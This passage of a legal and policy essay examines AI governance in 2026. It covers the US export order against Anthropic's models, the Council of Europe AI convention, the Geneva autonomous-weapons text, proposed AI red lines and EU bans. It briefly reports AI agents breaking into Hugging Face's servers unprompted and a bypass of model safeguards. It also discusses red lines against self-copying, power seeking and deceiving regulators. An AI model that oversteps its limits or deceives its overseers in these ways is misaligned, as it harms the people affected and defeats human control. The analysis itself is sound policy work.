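Before that formal repeal, the same administration had used export law against AI models much more aggressively. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

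The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to find security flaws. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

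The order's legality remains doubtful because it is unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the model weights fit export law best. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the models' answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary for a cyberattack tool. However, the letter named the models and did not identify any such answers.

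Export controls may not cover remote access to a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think the law already covered it.

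The government might argue that access to a model can become a slow way of copying it through distillation, in which people send the model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out this argument but finds it unconvincing, because export law already deals with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

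The episode shows that a government can quickly cut off access to a model while a company keeps the only copies. Anthropic withdrew two products worldwide within hours, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights. The order was also crude, since it deprived Americans of models they were legally entitled to use. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a broader shift from controlling who possesses AI to controlling who uses it. Companies then have to judge their customers' intentions, and may have commercial reasons to judge generously.

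The regulation of November 2026 deals with remote access in a more traditional way, by controlling hardware. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. This lets the government influence the online services that run on those chips.

All of these are national rules. They bind companies under US jurisdiction, and no other state has to adopt them, or keep them if the United States changes its policy. A treaty could require its parties to license exports of model weights in the same way, but each party would still need its own law and officials to enforce the requirement.

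### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI in general. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024 to Council members and to states outside Europe. It needed five ratifications, including three from Council members, to enter into force.

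The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, with no threshold of size or capability. Its rules apply to activities during a system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must provide for transparency, oversight, risk assessment and remedies for people whose rights AI has violated. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but the convention itself does not ban any.

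The convention's obligations are strictest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. They would cover a police force that used AI to decide whom to search. For other private companies, each state may either apply the obligations directly or address the risks through other suitable measures, so two states could regulate the same chatbot quite differently and both comply.

Article 3 contains three important limits:

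- **National defence** is outside the convention altogether. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes it from the organisation's work.
- **National security** activities are exempt if a state chooses, though they must still comply with international law, including human rights law.
- **Research and development** is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

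The exception for testing could matter in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. If a company tested hacking agents in a way that could expose hospital records, the research exemption might not apply. Publishing a model would also normally end the exemption, because people could then use it, but the convention has no rule on whether companies may publish weights or what must happen to copies.

The convention regulates activities instead of models, so it does not have to label a dual-use program as good or bad. The same model can therefore be covered in one use and not in another. The convention applies when a city uses the model to assess housing applications, but not when an air force uses an identical copy to select targets or when an autonomous weapon strikes a school.

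## The proposed international rules on autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, so any new treaty rules on weapons like the general's must come from another forum. States have mainly tried to write them under the CCW, whose parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future "instrument", a term that covers both binding and non-binding agreements. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result at a meeting a week later. According to the United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the work had taken 30 days of formal sessions over three years.

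The adopted text defines autonomous weapons, prohibits some uses of them and lists measures for keeping people in control of the rest. It also covers testing and accountability. The *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of 18 December for the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), already had this structure. The draft is a good guide to the adopted text but not identical to it, because delegations kept changing the wording until the last night of negotiations.

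### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The December draft defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with technology that lets them identify, select and engage a target on their own. The adopted definition also covers several weapons acting together, such as a swarm of drones, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

A weapon can meet this definition even if people decided what kind of target it should look for, because the weapon may still find the particular target itself. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that users can launch into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the signals it detects with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a match.

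The definition does not cover a weapon fired at a target that people have selected. The adopted text extends this exception to a "specific group of targets", a phrase that delegations debated at length. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had chosen each one. Ireland warned of a loophole, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. For example, an officer might select a column of military lorries at noon, and refugees might join it by three o'clock.

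The chair kept the disputed phrase but put an interpretation on record shortly before the group adopted the text. According to a United Nations transcript, the people responsible for the attack must themselves have determined the group of targets, such as a particular formation. "Any tank in this valley" would only be a category, so a weapon that chose among those tanks would still be autonomous.

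### Why capability matters more than purpose

The chair also recorded that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. The definition therefore depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals to make the definition depend on those factors but did not adopt them.

This matters for software because a small change can remove the human from an attack. Suppose a company sells an armed drone that can find and attack vehicles by itself but waits for an officer's approval by default. If the definition depended on purpose, the company could say it designed the drone to assist officers. Under the capability test, the drone is an autonomous weapon system because it can already carry out all three tasks alone.

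A drone that cannot yet attack by itself but could after an update is harder to classify. The chair's statement does not settle whether "capable" refers only to the software now installed. If possible future updates counted, the definition would include almost every armed drone with a camera and a computer. The narrower reading would let an army keep thousands of drones outside the rules and convert them overnight, but it is still more workable, provided that the army has to review the update before using it.

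The United States had long preferred to classify weapons by how people use them. An American statement to the group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), describes a missile that can recognise tanks. If an operator fires it at a particular tank, the US military calls it semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and find a tank, it may count as autonomous. The Geneva definition is based on what a weapon can do, but its exception for targets that people have chosen also depends on how the weapon is used. The two approaches would probably classify the missile in the American example the same way.

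Delegations also disagreed about the word "lethal". South Korea wanted the main definition to refer to lethal force or to causing a person's death. Panama objected that international humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. The definition in the December draft still covered a system even when it was used only to injure people or destroy objects. The draft left room to exclude certain types of system later, possibly including ship defences such as Aegis and Phalanx. The United States said in a submission to the UN that these had been in use for decades without controversy.

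### The prohibitions

Most of the prohibitions in the December draft repeated rules that apply to every weapon. States could not use autonomous weapons that were inherently indiscriminate or caused unnecessary suffering, or direct any autonomous weapon at civilians. A more specific prohibition covered weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances". The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes this as a way of putting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

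It is uncertain how this rule would apply to Coco's general, who could anticipate that the weapon would make some mistakes but not which buildings it would hit. The word "limited" may be more useful to a prosecutor or claimant state than "anticipated". A 3 per cent error rate might harm nobody in an empty desert, but in a city full of schools the general had no way to limit the harm. Even so, the rule refers back to international humanitarian law, which sets no maximum error rate.

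The December draft also called on states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed this paragraph the day before the group adopted the text. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without such a rule, the text would restrict an army's use of an unlawful weapon but would not clearly stop a company from building and exporting it.

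### Human judgement and control

The December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. That phrase is vague on its own, so the draft lists measures states should take. The table applies four of them to the general's weapon.

| Measure in the December draft | What it could have meant for the general |
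|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | An officer considers before launch whether the likely strikes would be lawful |
| Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | The weapon may attack only rocket launchers, in one district, for an hour, and no more than ten times |
| No significant change to the mission without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | The weapon cannot teach itself during the mission to treat high walls as a sign of an enemy compound |
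| A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself | Officers can stop the weapon after its first mistaken strike |

The limit on engagements shows what these measures can and cannot achieve. With an independent 3 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one mistake falls from about 95 per cent over 100 strikes to

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or 26 per cent over ten. But if the general simply relaunched the weapon ten times, the total risk would be 95 per cent again. The limit helps only if someone uses each pause to look for mistakes and can cancel the next mission.

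The order of the words "human", "judgement" and "control" also matters. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegations to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". But the chair spoke of "control and human judgment" when he presented the adopted text. A state could argue that this wording allows software to provide some of the control, for example by enforcing a geographical boundary. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States had sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgement.

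#### Who has to assess the target?

The hardest legal question is how much of the assessment a human must perform. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether this kind of target is lawful, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is such a target. Before launch, an officer can decide that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but cannot confirm that a vehicle the weapon will detect an hour later is a launcher.

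According to Sari, the ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari objects that this would imply all autonomous weapons are unlawful, because nobody can confirm a target that the weapon has not yet found. He therefore interprets the draft as requiring a human to answer for the legal assessment, but not to carry out every part of it.

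Sari is right about the timing, but the conditions of use can greatly reduce what remains to be confirmed. A weapon can get little wrong if a navy releases it for ten minutes over a patch of open sea that contains only two enemy warships, but almost everything depends on the machine if an army releases it in a city for a day. Sari also suggests programming weapons to break off whenever an attack would require a judgement beyond their abilities, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. In a city, such a weapon might have to break off most of its attacks.

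### Testing, updates and accountability

The December draft also covers the period before and after an attack. Besides weapons reviews, it calls for realistic testing, operator training, and measures against biased data and automation bias. States should review any change that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. That would include an update that made a classifier more accurate overall but worse at recognising schools.

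According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in international humanitarian law. The chair kept the paragraph and added an explanation of what the terms required. Traceability could help investigators find out why a weapon struck a school, but the December draft did not specify which records an army must keep or let any international body inspect them.

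The December draft repeated the group's 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It would require states to investigate incidents, suppress violations and operate the weapons within a human chain of command. These duties would make it harder for the general's state to ignore the school strike, but they would not lower the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge, so the general could still escape conviction at the International Criminal Court.

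### What the group left out

The ICRC wanted two additions that went beyond existing law. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people directly. It would have covered any system that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Ottawa Convention.

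The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons that target people would almost always create a serious risk of unlawful killing, including of soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Tanks are usually easy to recognise, but a fighter who has just surrendered may look much the same as a moment earlier. The ICRC also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to acquire these weapons if armies develop them. Police may generally use force only when it is absolutely necessary, which cannot be determined by matching a person to a target profile.

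The other addition would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and military radars. Many lawful targets are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and returns to ordinary use before the strike. A version of this limit in the December draft restricted the weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter, but the group later removed it.

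This limit might have protected the school. If the enemy compound was an ordinary building that fighters had taken over, it would not have been military by nature, and the limit would have barred the general from using an autonomous weapon to search for it, however accurate the weapon was. But a purpose-built base would still have been a permitted target, and a weapon searching for one could still have mistaken a school for it.

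### What the text binds anyone to do

The adopted text does not bind states, and Turkey made a detailed statement before its adoption to keep it non-binding. Turkey understood the word "must" in the text to restate obligations that each state already had, so that the text would not extend Additional Protocol I to states that have not joined it, such as Turkey. Turkey also refused to treat the text as proof of customary law, and denied that the text required constant human control or the sharing of source code and training data.

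One state's interpretation does not bind the other 127 parties, but it weakens any later argument that consensus on the text shows they all accepted its rules as custom. France and Portugal, which supported the text, also said during the talks that the group was not negotiating a treaty. A court could still use the document as evidence of what states considered reasonable in 2026. For instance, if an army released a weapon it could not switch off, it would have to explain why it ignored a precaution its own government had endorsed.

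### The votes and the new mandate

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution that arranged a meeting on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

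China abstained in October. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes a French researcher who describes China's position as calculated ambiguity, because the country supports a binding agreement "when conditions have matured". The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted negotiations to take one year.

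The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, but that opposition to the plan from the United States, Russia and Israel prevented consensus.

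The parties gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The group is to recommend by 2028 whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The choice of "elaborate" matters less than it may seem. The General Assembly used the same verb when it created the committee that wrote the UN Convention against Cybercrime, but that mandate called for a convention from the start. The Geneva mandate lets opponents of a treaty take part for two years and then reject one. It still goes further than the group's previous task, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument.

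### The case for a treaty and the case for existing law

Russia told the other parties in September that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines.

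These states can point out that indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful. A new treaty would therefore either repeat existing law or prohibit some weapons that a careful army could use lawfully. If a machine could recognise surrendering soldiers better than a frightened 19-year-old can, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might lead to more deaths. Sari adds that rules based on today's division of work between people and machines will soon be out of date.

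Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to each government. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. For example, two armies might both accept the duty to take precautions, but one might let a weapon search a city for ten minutes and the other for a week. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues that states should act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office fears armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

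A precise ban would also be easier to apply after an attack. Under existing law, a state accused of attacking civilians can answer that its officers made an honest and reasonable mistake. If a treaty prohibited target profiles that represent people, a claimant would only have to show that the weapon used such a profile. The rule would sometimes prohibit a careful attack, just as a speed limit sometimes stops a skilled driver from safely going faster. Whether the rule is worth that drawback depends partly on how autonomous weapons compare with soldiers, and Bo thinks nobody can yet make that comparison properly. Russia's claim that the weapons reduce harm is therefore a weak reason to reject every new limit, but it is a reason to write the limits narrowly.

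The case for a treaty is weaker if its supporters settle for making the December draft binding. This would usefully turn the draft's measures on human control into duties. But its main prohibitions largely restate existing law, and phrases such as "context-appropriate" would let governments keep disagreeing. The ICRC's two additions would do more to change what armies may do.

### Negotiating outside the CCW

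Willing states could write a treaty outside the CCW, without giving every CCW party a veto. States have done so twice. In May 1996, the CCW's parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited supporters of a ban to work on a separate treaty, and states signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997. After the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions in November 2006, Norway started a separate process that produced a ban in May 2008.

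The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are both stronger than anything the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would have agreed to, and each has more than 100 parties. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither. Countries outside a treaty can come under pressure to respect its ban, but the pressure has limits. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

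This approach is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Mines and cluster munitions kept injuring farmers and children years after wars ended, and photographs of the victims helped campaigners make both weapons shameful. With a drone, it may be impossible to tell from the wreckage whether a person chose the target. Autonomy is also likely to matter more to major armies than mines did, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A government that expects to face autonomous weapons may be unwilling to give them up while its enemy keeps them.

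The General Assembly is another possible forum. It includes all 193 UN members, compared with the CCW's 128 parties, and can start negotiations by majority vote. It did this for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. The October vote of 163 to 5 suggests that a majority would also support talks on autonomous weapons, but voting for negotiations is much easier than accepting limits that Russia and the United States reject.

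Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and the United Kingdom considers the CCW uniquely suited to the work. Preferring the CCW makes sense if the aim is to bind the states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons, but so far it has produced no binding rule on them. A separate treaty would bind its members immediately, including some that make sensors, chips and drone parts, and it could contain the ban on targeting people that was left out in Geneva. However, it would do little for civilians in wars fought by states that did not join.

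The willing states could use the CCW's mandate until 2028 while preparing a separate treaty in case the talks fail, which would give opponents a reason to compromise. However, waiting would give armies two more years to buy the weapons and become attached to them. A separate treaty would also change the balance of power inside the CCW, where its supporters also have a veto. In 2011, states that supported the ban on cluster munitions helped block a weaker CCW protocol backed by the United States because they feared it would make the weapons acceptable again.

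## Proposed red lines for AI and their legal status

The Geneva talks concern only weapons. Scientists, campaigners and some governments also want "red lines" that rule out certain uses, behaviours and capabilities of AI, however carefully companies might manage them. No treaty yet sets a worldwide red line specifically for AI, and some proposals would be much easier to write into a treaty than others.

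### Four things a red line can forbid

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal that two non-profit organisations launched in 2025, divides red lines into limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave. The World Economic Forum (2025) does the same. The distinction is too coarse for legal purposes because the Global Call treats whatever a system "can do" as behaviour, which groups acts with capabilities. A system that has copied itself without permission has acted, and logs may contain evidence of it, but a system that could help someone make a biological weapon may never have done so. Other proposals would stop companies at a stage of development, before anyone knows what the finished system can do.

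| What the red line forbids | Example | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A use | Letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons without a human decision | Orders, procedures or software showing that no person had to approve a launch |
| A behaviour | A system copying itself without permission | Logs showing that the system made the copy and that nobody had authorised it |
| A capability | Substantial help in making a biological weapon | Tests showing that people get much further with the system than without it |
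| A stage of development | Training a model above a set limit, or building superintelligence | For a limit, records of chips and computing time; for superintelligence, no agreed test exists |

A ban on a use of AI is the easiest to write, because it restricts what people do with the technology, not the technology itself. Proving a breach can still be very hard. A breach of a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, for example, would be hard to prove because no nuclear power lets outsiders inspect its launch procedures. When the ban is on a behaviour of the AI system, the evidence usually appears only after the system has misbehaved.

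A ban on an AI capability can apply before any harm occurs, but it needs a threshold for how much help from a model is too much. Suppose evaluators ask volunteers to plan a harmless stand-in for a weapon, and 10 per cent succeed without the model and 30 per cent with it. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, the model would also have tripled the success rate, but only two more people in every thousand would have succeeded. A treaty that forbade "substantial" help would need to specify whether to measure it by the ratio or the difference between the two rates, and how skilled the volunteers should be.

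### Appeals by scientists and campaigners

In March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement in Beijing at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five red lines:

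- **Replication or improvement:** no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
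- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross these lines, so that regulators would not have to prove the opposite. They also wanted governments to register large training runs and to make access to world markets depend on meeting common standards.

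Whether the Hugging Face breach crossed a red line depends on how the line is worded. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's servers without anyone telling them to, but it is unclear whether the damage amounted to serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The Beijing text also forbids being able to carry out such an attack. Under that wording, the models may have crossed the line before the breach began, and a model that could do the same but never did would also have crossed it.

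The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The number has since passed 300. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had not done so.

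The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists possible prohibitions but does not endorse any particular one, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples range from AI control of nuclear launches to systems that pose as humans without disclosing it. Its organisers report that the same six subjects came up in every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. This is an encouraging sign of shared concerns, but still far from agreement on specific rules.

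Neither appeal has legal force, because private individuals cannot make international law. The appeals' influence depends on whether governments take up their proposals, as some did with the campaign against landmines.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that is vastly more capable than humans. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion that nobody knows how to control such a system, so states should prohibit anyone from developing it. Miotti notes that an autumn 2025 call for a ban had backers as different as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 150 British and Canadian legislators have also called for binding limits.

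The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, as worded in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, would keep the ban in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A treaty would have to name the body that decides when scientists agree. Otherwise one government could declare the conditions met while another denied it.

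Proof is a bigger difficulty, because nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, and its opponents think that testing afterwards would be too late. Drafters could use a substitute, such as a limit on training compute. They could also borrow the approach of the Chemical Weapons Convention and prohibit development for the purpose of building superintelligence. That purpose might be easy to prove at first, since Miotti quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the company "a superintelligence research company". But a company could quickly change how it describes itself and continue the same work.

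The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including the most ordinary programs. A treaty that banned superintelligence without defining it could therefore be read very differently in Washington and in London.

Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* describes a July 2026 statement by more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They fear that AI systems will start improving their successors faster than people can understand the results. The proposal is milder than a ban because it would prepare a way to slow this work without forbidding it, though the same tools could later be used to enforce a red line.

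### Binding bans in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act shows what red lines look like once they become law. Since February 2025, it has prohibited several AI practices, including:

- manipulating people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet;
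- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act applies directly in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that sell AI systems there. Breaking one of these bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Social scoring shows what legal force adds. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that opposed using AI for social scoring, but a government that ignores the recommendation breaks no legal obligation. In the EU, the same practice can lead to a fine, and a court can interpret the prohibition.

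Article 5 of the EU AI Act consists almost entirely of bans on uses of AI. It does not prohibit self-replicating models or the development of superintelligence. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, but this only places extra duties on the developer. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could not stop a member state from automating a nuclear launch.

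These bans have exceptions. Police may not normally use live facial recognition in public places, but a member state can allow it for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child, usually with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Turning a slogan about mass surveillance into law took several pages of conditions, and a worldwide treaty would probably need similar ones.

### Calls by governments

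On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Finland and Norway led it, and the first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The appeal declares that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It calls for shared reporting of serious incidents and mandatory testing before companies deploy their models. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

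The last phrase sounds like a red line, but the leaders' proposal would have governments hold a meeting, whereas a developer whose model crossed a red line would have to stop. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

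Some campaigners found this too weak. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

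France brought some governments and companies together on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the resulting Paris Call commits developers to disclose known risks, allow independent evaluations and build ways to shut their models down. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Clarifying liability could eventually help the victims of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

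On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, but its declarations are normally soft law, so the compact would bind members only if they wrote it as a treaty.

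### What the United States and China have agreed

The clearest red line the United States and China share concerns nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), the White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary contained the same point.

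Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet that The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither measure forbids anything. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said AI development should always be "under human control", while Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

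The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was. The United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident, and it is unclear what either would have to report. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, the channel would have let American officials call their Chinese counterparts, but it might not have required them to.

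Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, saying Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

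TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets in a minute is involved in a military decision. If that much participation is enough, the agreement would change very little about how either army uses decision-support systems.

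### When a declaration binds a state

A text called a declaration may or may not be binding, depending on its terms and the circumstances in which it was made. In a 1978 case between Greece and Turkey, the ICJ held that even a joint press communiqué can be a binding agreement, but found that this one did not commit the two countries to bring their dispute to the court.

A state can also bind itself by a public statement, without any promise in return. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year, the French president and ministers publicly announced that France would stop these tests after that summer's series. The ICJ held that France was now legally obliged to stop because it had made the commitment publicly and, in the court's view, had meant to be bound by it.

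In 2006 the International Law Commission summarised the rules on when a state's promise is legally binding. The state must show an intention to be bound, and its promise must be clear and specific. If the meaning is doubtful, courts read the promise narrowly. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can make such promises on any subject, but other officials can do so only within their own fields.

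The American and Chinese statements on AI do not appear to meet this standard. Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" for human control, which expresses an opinion about what is wise, but they did not promise to do or avoid anything in particular. Bessent, a treasury secretary, was describing a military understanding in a television interview. In a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the ICJ was reluctant to treat a president's remark to journalists as binding because the two countries could easily have made an ordinary agreement, as the United States and China could.

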